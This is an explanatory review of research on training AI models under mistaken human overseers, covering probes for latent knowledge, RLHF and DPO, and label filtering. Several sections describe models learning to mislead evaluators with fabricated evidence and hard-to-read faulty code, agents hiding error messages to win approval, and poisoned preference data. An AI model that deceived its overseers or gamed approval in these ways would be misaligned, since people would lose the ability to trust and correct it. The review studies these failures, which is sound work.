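- When checking a sum, he accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high.

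Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' internal states, using only prompts that had Alice's name and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. On these prompts, the right answer and the model's answer are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. The translator and the simulator are ambiguous in the same way. To find out which answer the probes had learned to track, the researchers tested them on the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob's name in the prompt.

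The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap, even though its training data included no hard questions and no prompts with Bob's name. When only the name changed and the difficulty stayed the same, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

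The models still contained information about the right answer when they answered as Bob. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap. Probes worked best on the middle layers, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output rather than the right answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe performed nearly as well as the best one on Alice's easy questions. Developers could apply this rule without correct labels for hard questions.

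Results varied a good deal around these averages. The best method closed 86% of the gap on the sentence comparisons but only 40% on science questions. On some datasets, such as the one about capitals, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the gap was small and the percentages mean little. In one model, using many differently worded prompts instead of one also cut the share of the gap closed from 63% to 41%, averaged over methods. Ending every prompt with the same standard question recovered most of that loss.

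Mallen and colleagues also built a detector for answers that a developer shouldn't trust. They recorded the probe scores from every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, used them to define a normal pattern, and measured how far each hard question fell from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on the datasets where models hadn't learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it was detecting more than the name.

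The experiments show that a model can learn to give predictable wrong answers and still keep a usable representation of the right ones. That supports the optimists, but all of the models had also trained on correct labels for Alice's questions, which probably strengthened the representation that the probes later found. Real students may be trained only on a mistaken overseer's labels, and would then lack this advantage.

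### When an opinion stands out more than the truth

The best probes in that study needed correct labels for easy questions. Other methods try to find a model's knowledge without any labels, which would avoid the overseer's mistakes altogether. In contrast-consistent search, or CCS, a model reads each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A probe then assigns a probability to each version, and training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss:

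[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises a probe if its two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalises it if they are close to one half. The idea is that a model's knowledge should meet both conditions, while few other things it represents will.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no property of the questions meets both conditions perfectly. One such property is whether Alice would say yes. If the probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 whenever Alice would say yes, and does the reverse otherwise, both terms of the loss are zero. The loss is therefore the same whether the probe tracks the truth or Alice's opinion, and which one it finds depends on what stands out in the model's internal state.

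Farquhar and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion parameters film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random, and then asked the model for its own. CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well when the prompt left out Alice's opinion, but when it was included, they predicted her opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The model's internal states still reflected the sentiment, forming smaller groups by sentiment within the larger groups by Alice's opinion.

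The probe seems to have found a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. In the prompt, Alice's opinion and the answer under test each contained the word "positive" or "negative", so the probe might only have detected whether the two words matched.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the prompt didn't state Alice's answer to the final question. In the worked examples, Alice sorted short texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the answer she would have given for company texts, while getting other topics right. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. So the effect doesn't depend on matching words, but it is less consistent when the opinion is only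 implied.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same weakness. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict what they write. Any reasonably coherent set of beliefs, including a mistaken overseer's, can pass a consistency test.

Mallen and colleagues found a related weakness using their own models. CCS closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it only on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, as its designers had intended. The additional data included questions on which Bob's answers differed from the truth, so the probe had another pattern to find. Supervised probes trained on easy questions did better, but they depend on the easy labels being correct.

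### A professor's answer and a politician's party

Farquhar's distractions were rather artificial, and nearly all of the evidence concerned CCS and similar methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic material. Some methods used only prompts, including one that repeatedly asked the model to label examples and put its latest labels into the next prompt. Others were unsupervised probes, and one was an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

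In the first test, Canavan and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model a school mathematics problem with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong. They then added a line saying that a professor had given a particular answer, chosen at random to match one of the solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For comparison, the researchers also changed the punctuation or verb tense of one solution, chosen at random.

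The other tests used material that already contained a competing feature. For political statements from a fact-checking website, the question in the prompt was whether each statement was accurate, but the statements also had a left or right lean unrelated to their accuracy. For comments from a news site, the question was whether each was sexually explicit, but some were also toxic.

| Task | Competing feature | Effect |
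|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right solution | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| Choosing the right solution | Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Choosing the right solution | Change of tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
| Judging whether a political statement is accurate | Political leaning | All but one family of methods tracked leaning more closely than accuracy |
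| Judging whether a comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | All but one method tracked toxicity about as closely or more closely |

When the prompt was about political leaning instead, every method tracked leaning, as it should. Canavan and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, regardless of the prompt.

The professor result is most relevant to the human simulator, since it shows that a stated human judgement can move a model's answers away from the truth more than superficial changes do. It isn't clear that the model was making a mistake, though. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, and without labels the model had no evidence that this professor's answers were random. A sensible person might also have deferred to the professor. But such deference is a problem when overseers are near the limit of what they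 can check, because their opinions are least reliable there.

The methods may also have followed political leaning partly because the model had little information about the facts for them to find. A model of this size, answering without written reasoning, may be unable to tell whether many of the statements are accurate, but it can usually tell which side a politician is on from the wording alone.

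An unsupervised probe can find features that matter in the hard problems, and Canavan and colleagues hoped that labelled easy problems might then show which of those features represents the truth. One method trained a single probe by adding the CCS loss on unlabelled hard problems to an ordinary loss on labelled easy ones. Others combined 128 or 256 probes, which started either from random directions in the model's internal state or from its principal components, the directions along which its states for opposite answers differ most.

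They weighted the probes in two ways. The first added probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the group more than half the time. The second gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy problems, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on them got about 55 times the weight of one that performed at chance.

The combinations of principal components were the only family of methods that tracked accuracy on the political statements at least as closely as they tracked political leaning. But no combination was reliable across all the tests. This may be partly because the easy problems were so easy. Knowing that 7 is larger than 5 has little to do with checking a politician's claim, so the easy-to-hard methods had a harder job than in Hase's experiments, where the easy questions came from the same subject as the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other sets of easy statements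 in early tests on the mathematics problems, but the results were similar.

Two further tests dealt with other things a developer wouldn't know about unlabelled hard problems. One is how many of the proposed answers are correct. CCS and the principal-component probe did much worse when fitted only to correct mathematics solutions than when fitted to an even mix of correct and wrong ones. Surprisingly, when all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as with the even mix, or better.

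We also may not know whether the model can answer a question at all. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer, and gave them to a model with 70 billion parameters. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the value judgements. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from within the mathematics solutions, where 50% would mean that both kinds of statement had the same spread of scores. Every method that used no correct labels for the mixed material scored below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. A probe's confidence can therefore be a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer.

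None of these methods changed the model's parameters, and Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, either on an overseer's labels or on the model's own labels. Their results show that human opinions and political leanings can be more prominent in a model than the truth, but not that fine-tuning would teach a student to follow them. Canavan and colleagues also warn that this failure would be hard to notice in real use. A probe that had found the overseer's opinion would give consistent, confident answers that the overseer agreed with.

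## What training on human approval does with mistaken approval

In the training described so far, the student learns from an overseer's labels on a fixed set of problems, so the training data contains only the mistakes the overseer made on those problems. Developers often add another stage, in which the student writes answers and people judge them. The student can then produce more of the kind of answer that people wrongly approve, and training rewards it for doing so.

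The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts from a model that has already learned to copy demonstrations, which are written examples of good answers. For each prompt, this model writes two answers and the overseer picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the scores predict the overseer's choices. The usual formula is

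P(overseer prefers y to y′) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

where r is the score, so an answer that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time. Some developers collect ratings of single answers instead, and the reward model learns to predict the ratings. In the last step, the student writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

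average score − β × (divergence between the student and the starting model)

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A larger β keeps the student closer to where it started, which leaves less room for training to raise its score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the student on the comparisons themselves. For one comparison, the loss is

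−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), y⁺ is the answer the overseer preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the student and the starting model give to an answer. The loss falls as the student makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. With a single batch of comparisons, DPO is close to training on fixed labels. Developers can also run it in rounds, with the latest student writing the answers each time, and then it can seek out the overseer's mistakes much as RLHF does.

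A reward model also makes its own mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that after training, the student may write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by having people check the highest-scoring answers, but this doesn't help if those people make the same mistakes.

### Three kinds of answer

An invented example shows how the overseer's mistakes can spread. Suppose 30% of a student's answers are correct, 60% are plainly wrong and 10% are persuasively wrong. The overseer approves 70% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the persuasively wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

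At the start, the overseer approves 36% of all answers. Correct answers therefore make up 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.36, or 58%, after the first round.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Approved | Overseer's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 58% | 17% | 25% | 65% | 42% |
| 2 | 63% | 3% | 35% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.3% | 41% | 78% | 55% |

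The first round helps a great deal because it removes most of the plainly wrong answers. After that, correct answers compete mainly with persuasive mistakes, which the overseer approves more often than correct ones. Accuracy peaks after two rounds, then falls to 29% by the eighth, slightly below where it started, while approval reaches 84%. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the student was still improving.

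The overseer's error rate more than doubles during training, even though they judge each kind of answer the same way throughout, because the student writes more of the answers they misjudge.

The same number of mistakes would not do this damage if they were spread evenly across both kinds of wrong answer. Suppose the overseer still approves 70% of correct answers but now approves 21.4% of each kind of wrong answer. The initial error rate is still 24%, but accuracy now rises to 58%, 82% and 94% over the three rounds.

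In this example, stopping early has the same effect as the penalty. If the score is the logarithm of the approval rate, *n* rounds of reweighting produce exactly the student that maximises the objective above with β = 1/*n*. The best whole number of rounds is two, or β = 1/2.

The more often the student makes persuasive mistakes at the start, the sooner they take over. When they start at 10% of answers, they outnumber correct answers after five rounds. If they started at 0.1%, with plainly wrong answers making up the difference, that would take 23 rounds. If the student never made them, training could not reinforce them.

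Evidence from automatic checkers also suggests that a mistake matters more if the student can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews reinforcement learning in which a program or a model judges the answers, and concludes that systematic errors the student can't exploit behave much like noise. In one case, faulty tests for short programs inflated the reward during training but didn't change accuracy on new problems. False approvals didn't become more common over 800 training steps. In another case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and students learned to answer in Chinese.

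The review also gives a rough accuracy threshold for judges. Those that were right at most 81% of the time made the student worse than it was at the start, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. The overseer in the example is right only 76% of the time at first but still helps for a while, so any such threshold probably depends on which answers the judge gets wrong.

Developers usually assess a reward model by how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this measure treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, when some are harmless or even helpful to training. Measures that accounted for the harm of errors usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, though their correlation with performance could still be weak.

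### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training a model on human approval makes it better at fooling people.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write tests and run the program.

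The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The verdicts from the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

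Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions for each task.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in true accuracy | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
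| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, where random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time.

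The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers, whereas the original model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one option to supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Its faulty programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

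Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the increase in errors.

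A probe barely beat chance at detecting this model's faulty programs, even though a similar method had detected deliberately planted faults in another model's programs almost perfectly.

### The reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since strongly criticized this design in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They examined the code and found two conditions in the reading task that the original paper doesn't mention. First, the reward model received only the question, the two options and the student's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. Second, the student was given only the beginning of the story during training. GPT-4o judged that this opening contained too little information to settle the question in 86% to 89% of cases. Under these conditions, the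 student could learn to be persuasive but not to be right more often.

Chandna and colleagues first used the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained students chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer student model, gave the full story to both the student and the reward model, and had the student reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

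To find out which change mattered, they cut the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore explains most of the improvement, while the original decline seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that cutting off long inputs is common and that they had never directly rewarded deceiving people. A commenter on another copy of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and that later papers had cited it as a natural example.

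The commenter is right about the presentation, and the missing story seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour. The omission matters less for what happens when overseers can't check the answers, since a judge who hasn't read the story is an extreme case of such an overseer. The corrected run doesn't test that case because its reward model had the full story and instructions for telling genuine quotations from false ones, which gave it a much better chance of rewarding the truth.

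The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, a limit that might have encouraged dense code. But the reward contained information about correctness, because a program had to pass two real tests. That makes the programming result the best evidence of the three, although it rests on ten evaluators and its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

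### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF does when evaluators have incomplete information. In one example, an AI agent has to install two programs, and the evaluator reads a log of the results. A failed installation produces an error message, but the agent can suppress it. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will prefer that log to one that shows an error, so the agent will learn to hide errors.

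The general argument is short. Let J be the average true value of what the agent does, and let J_obs be the average value that the evaluator believes it has. RLHF maximises J_obs. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the value and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

In the three-answer example, J is accuracy and J_obs is the approval rate. After three rounds, 58.3% of answers are correct. The overseer wrongly approves 37.2% of all answers and wrongly rejects 17.5%, so the approval rate is 58.3 + 37.2 − 17.5, or 78%.

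Now compare the agent that looks best to the evaluator with the one that is truly best, assuming that neither is best by the other standard. The first agent has the higher J_obs and the lower J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for it. There are only two ways for that to happen:

- The evaluator overestimates the agent more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example.
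- The evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent does less valuable work as a result. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. An example is an agent that prints a long log to prove that an installation succeeded when the evaluator would rather not have to read it.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, but it allows the evaluator's beliefs to be wrong in any way. It should therefore also apply to an overseer who sees every line of a program but understands only some of them. Lang and colleagues also show that the problem extends to DPO. The theorem concerns the best possible agents after unlimited feedback, so it gives the direction in which training pushes but not how far a real student will move that way.

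Developers could do better if they knew what evaluators believe when they see a given log. Lang and colleagues tested this idea in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three of the four simulations, once by luck.

The version failed in the remaining simulation because the feedback fit more than one answer. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator considers both equally likely and the average is 5, suppressing errors could be worth 0 and leaving them visible 10, or the reverse. More feedback of the same kind can't show which is true, just as Li and Cai found that unlabelled problems can't show which supervisor is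 better.

### When the demonstrations are unreliable too

Wen and colleagues studied only mistaken approval, but an overseer who can't judge answers to a hard problem probably can't write good ones either. Real comparisons may also be less dependable than they appear. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also found that when half of the comparisons were corrupted, a reward model was no better than chance at picking good answers, even though the scores it gave to its picks kept rising. The failure is expected at that error rate, but the rising scores are more worrying because developers often rely on them.

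Some of the inconsistency in real data is also systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Harmfulness is partly a matter of values, so these reversals don't mean the original verdicts were false. Such problems can be hard to spot in published work because most major RLHF papers don't report annotator agreement in their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

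Ye and colleagues tested what happens when both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, the weak supervisor was two copies of a small language model. One was trained on correct demonstrations, then wrote new and often faulty ones for the student. The other was trained to tell good demonstrations from poorer attempts, then compared pairs of answers. The tasks were mathematical word problems, database queries and following instructions safely.

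In every setting, plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's demonstrations produced a student that did better than the supervisor, as in the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues. But the student also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes and did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

DPO was supposed to close that gap. Ye and colleagues ran it for several rounds, with the student writing new answers each time and the small model comparing them. DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. When they replaced the small model's choices with perfect ones on the word problems, DPO did improve the student, whether it had started from faulty demonstrations or only correct ones. The unreliable comparisons were therefore enough to make DPO fail.

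Much of the difficulty comes from the penalty on moving away from the starting model. β sets the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β gave better results when the comparisons were perfect, because the student was free to change. But with unreliable comparisons, a small β let the student learn the supervisor's mistakes, and accuracy fell. Only a narrow range of fairly large values gave any improvement. A penalty strong enough to protect the student from bad comparisons also kept it close to its starting model, which had learned from bad demonstrations and needed to change a lot.

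### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues proposed a way around this called iterative label refinement. It uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of training the student on them directly. Each round works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't repeat answers it has memorised.
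3. Ask the supervisor to choose between each new answer and the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with those where the supervisor was most confident.

After the last round, the original pretrained model is fine-tuned on the repaired demonstrations. No penalty keeps it close to the first student, so it can end up very different, and the earlier student's behavior can affect it only through the data.

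Refinement beat DPO by modest margins in all four settings with small-model supervisors. The table gives the approximate range of scores across both methods over six rounds. The score for instructions is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to a reference answer.

| Task | Supervisor's parameters | Student's parameters | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 2 billion | 7 billion | 35–39% |
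| Word problems | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66–72% |
| Database queries | 2 billion | 70 billion | 36–44% |
| Following instructions | 2 billion | 7 billion | 59–67% |

The gain could therefore have been at most about four points in the first setting and about eight in the last two. Replacing demonstrations with the student's answers without asking the supervisor made performance worse, so the comparisons did contribute something.

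Ye and colleagues then had people working under time limits provide both the demonstrations and the comparisons for the instruction-following task, with a 70-billion-parameter student model. Refinement again did better than DPO, which they tried with four values of β from 0.01 to 1. Scores ranged from roughly 40% to 50%. In both rounds, participants preferred the model's answer to the human demonstration with at least moderate confidence about 20% of the time. A time limit may not closely imitate a real lack of competence.

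Refinement depends on people being better at comparing answers than at writing them. Ye and colleagues reason that the demonstrations will improve as long as the overseer picks the better answer more than half the time. This condition can hold at first and then fail, as the three kinds of answer from earlier show. Suppose the demonstrations start with the same mix as before, the model's new answers always match the current mix, and there is no limit on replacements. The overseer always prefers a persuasive mistake to a correct answer, and a correct answer to a plain mistake.

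| Round | Correct before | Correct after | Persuasively wrong after | Overseer picks the correct answer over a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 19% | 86% of the time |
| 2 | 45% | 53% | 34% | 65% of the time |
| 3 | 53% | 41% | 57% | 27% of the time |

Refinement removes the obvious mistakes, which the overseer judges well, so a larger share of the remaining comparisons are ones the overseer judges badly. A cap of 15% would slow this process but not reverse it. In practice, refinement may be safer than RLHF because the models that propose new answers have only learned to imitate demonstrations and weren't trained directly to win approval. Ye and colleagues didn't test a supervisor that consistently preferred a particular kind of mistake.

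*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports that training on only the comparisons a weak model was most confident about worked substantially better than training on the full set of human comparisons. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that DPO always fails with a weak supervisor.

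## Deciding which labels to leave out

The most direct way to keep an overseer's mistakes out of training is to discard the labels on problems the overseer can't judge. This restores a clean difficulty split, with correct labels on easy problems and none on hard ones. But the developer loses coverage of the hard problems, and must first find out which problems the overseer can judge.

In the earlier example, a reviewer who judges programs by their tests labels 700 short ones correctly and approves all 300 long ones, 100 of which have a hidden bug. Dropping those 300 labels removes every mistake, but it also removes 200 correct labels and leaves the student with no labelled examples of long programs. If long programs go wrong in ways that short ones don't, the student has to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

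The developer can't place the cutoff exactly without knowing which labels are wrong. They must estimate difficulty instead, and the available measures often disagree. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of questions, its ratings matched human ratings and small models' confidence more closely in mathematics than in some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may have made them easier for small models. A single cutoff may not exist, since a reviewer might judge long programs in a familiar programming language better than short ones in an unfamiliar language.

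### Keeping the most confident labels

The overseer's own confidence may be a better guide because it applies to each label separately. Burns and colleagues tested it with small models as weak supervisors. They trained the student on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, but not once it was right 70% to 80% of the time, both on language tasks and in chess. They didn't fully tune the method, and the experiments were preliminary.

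The supervisors were typically well calibrated, so the labels the filter kept should have been more accurate than those it discarded. The benefit probably disappeared because a student already averages out much of the random error in fairly good labels, while the filter discards at least 80% of the training data.

Good calibration doesn't rule out systematic error, however, because all the mistakes at a given level of confidence can fall on one kind of problem.

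The filter can do harm when the wrong labels are the confident ones. Suppose a developer keeps the 200 most confident of the 1,000 program labels. Each reviewer in this table mislabels 100 long programs and no short ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong labels before filtering | Wrong labels among the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors on long programs and is less sure about them | 10% | 0% |
| Goes by the tests and is equally sure about every program | 10% | about 10% |
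| Goes by the tests and is surer about long programs because they have more tests | 10% | about 33% |

With the third reviewer, the filter keeps only long programs, a third of which are broken. It discards all the labels that the reviewer got right for good reasons.

Real people fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose every question in Koriat's 2008 experiment had the average confidence of its group (80% for a consensus on the right answer, 69% for a consensus on a wrong one and 65% for no consensus), and a developer discarded those below 68%. This would remove the questions without a consensus and raise the accuracy of the remaining labels from 58% to about 65%. But the share of wrong labels that came from misleading questions would rise from 23% to 59%. The filter would mostly remove errors that a student could average out, and keep those the student is likely to learn.

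### Giving confident comparisons more weight

A developer can also keep every label and make the student learn less from the doubtful ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* does this for comparisons between two answers. The weak supervisor is a model with 125 million or 500 million parameters, usually trained on 30% of a set of human comparisons. It then labels the rest, and the student trains on its labels using DPO or a similar method. If the supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability *p* of being the better one, the loss for that comparison is multiplied by

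weight = 2p − 1

A comparison at 55% therefore gets a weight of 0.1 and one at 95% gets 0.9.

The researchers scored each student by how often a separate reward model rated its answer above one from the same model before preference training. Averaged over two pairs of models and three datasets, students scored 72.3% with weighting, 68.5% when trained on only the 30% of comparisons with the highest confidence, and 67.5% with the top 40%. Weighting also avoids choosing a cutoff, and the best cutoff varied between datasets.

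These supervisors agreed with the human choices only about 65% of the time, so the benefit of using confidence fits the finding that filtering helps when labels are poor. The researchers also report that the weighted labels usually worked better than human ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most results come from single runs, and the baseline student, trained on human labels from the same combined dataset, scored 64.4% in one comparison and 71.5% in another. That seven-point difference is larger than many of the reported gains.

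High confidence didn't always reflect good judgement either. In one example, a person wants to get away with not paying taxes. The supervisor preferred, with a weight of 0.9999, the reply "You can download it from your browser" to another irrelevant reply.

The researchers tested the effect of bias in the human data behind the supervisor. They first trained the supervisor mostly on comparisons about harmlessness or mostly on comparisons about helpfulness. Students then did worse on whichever quality had fewer comparisons. Relative to a balanced mixture, they lost 3.1 points on helpfulness and 4.4 on harmlessness with weighting, and 4.1 and 4.9 without it.

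The second test is closer to systematic error. The researchers picked comparisons in which one answer was clearly more harmful than the other and reversed the labels to mark the more harmful answer as better. They mixed these comparisons into the supervisor's training data and measured how harmless the resulting student was.

| Share of poisoned data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
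| Student's score with weighting | 69.3% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Student's score without weighting | 70.1% | 66.0% | 64.7% | 62.2% |

Weighting roughly halved the damage between the first and last columns, from 7.9 points to 4.2, but didn't prevent it entirely. As the share of poisoned data grew, the supervisor increasingly preferred harmful answers, and a supervisor that has learned a bias can be confident in its biased choices. The reversed labels were on comparisons with an obvious right answer. Near the limit of what people can check, human mistakes would fall on less obvious cases, which the researchers didn't test.

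Weighting by confidence helped little when the student wrote new answers during training and the weak supervisor judged them. On one dataset, the student scored 55.1% with weighting and 56.3% without, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model judged the answers. On another, it scored 46.2% with weighting, meaning the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. The researchers attribute this to the supervisor's training on older answers, which looked quite different from the student's new ones.

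### Learning which labels to trust

Confidence is a poor guide if an overseer is unaware of their mistakes. A developer who has some correct answers can instead look for signs that a label is wrong, whether or not the labeller felt sure. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with weak supervisors that are language models:

1. Have the supervisor answer questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
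2. Record the supervisor's internal state at the last token of each answer. For the smallest supervisor, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from those numbers whether the answer was right. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
4. Have the supervisor answer new questions, keep the answers with the highest scores, and train the student on them.

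The trust function gets information about the question and the answer only through the supervisor's internal state. That state may contain signs of a mistake that don't appear in the supervisor's stated confidence.

The method needs many correct answers to learn from. For general knowledge, the trust function learned from about 100,000 questions in MMLU and then scored answers to five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, it learned from the MATH competition problems and scored answers to harder olympiad problems. For chess, it learned from Lichess puzzles and scored other puzzles from the same collection. Its AUROC for telling right chess answers from wrong ones was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, and 0.96 with 50,000.

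Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used correct answers to decide how many labels to keep. On the knowledge questions, for example, they kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. They didn't use the correct answers to choose which labels to keep, but a developer without correct answers would have to set the number some other way.

The table shows students' accuracy after training on the same number of labels chosen in different ways. OLMo2 and Qwen3 are families of open models, and the sizes are in billions of parameters.

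| Task | Supervisor and student | Random labels | Most confident | Most trusted | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | OLMo2, 1 and 13 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 and 8 | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess | OLMo2, 1 and 13 | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
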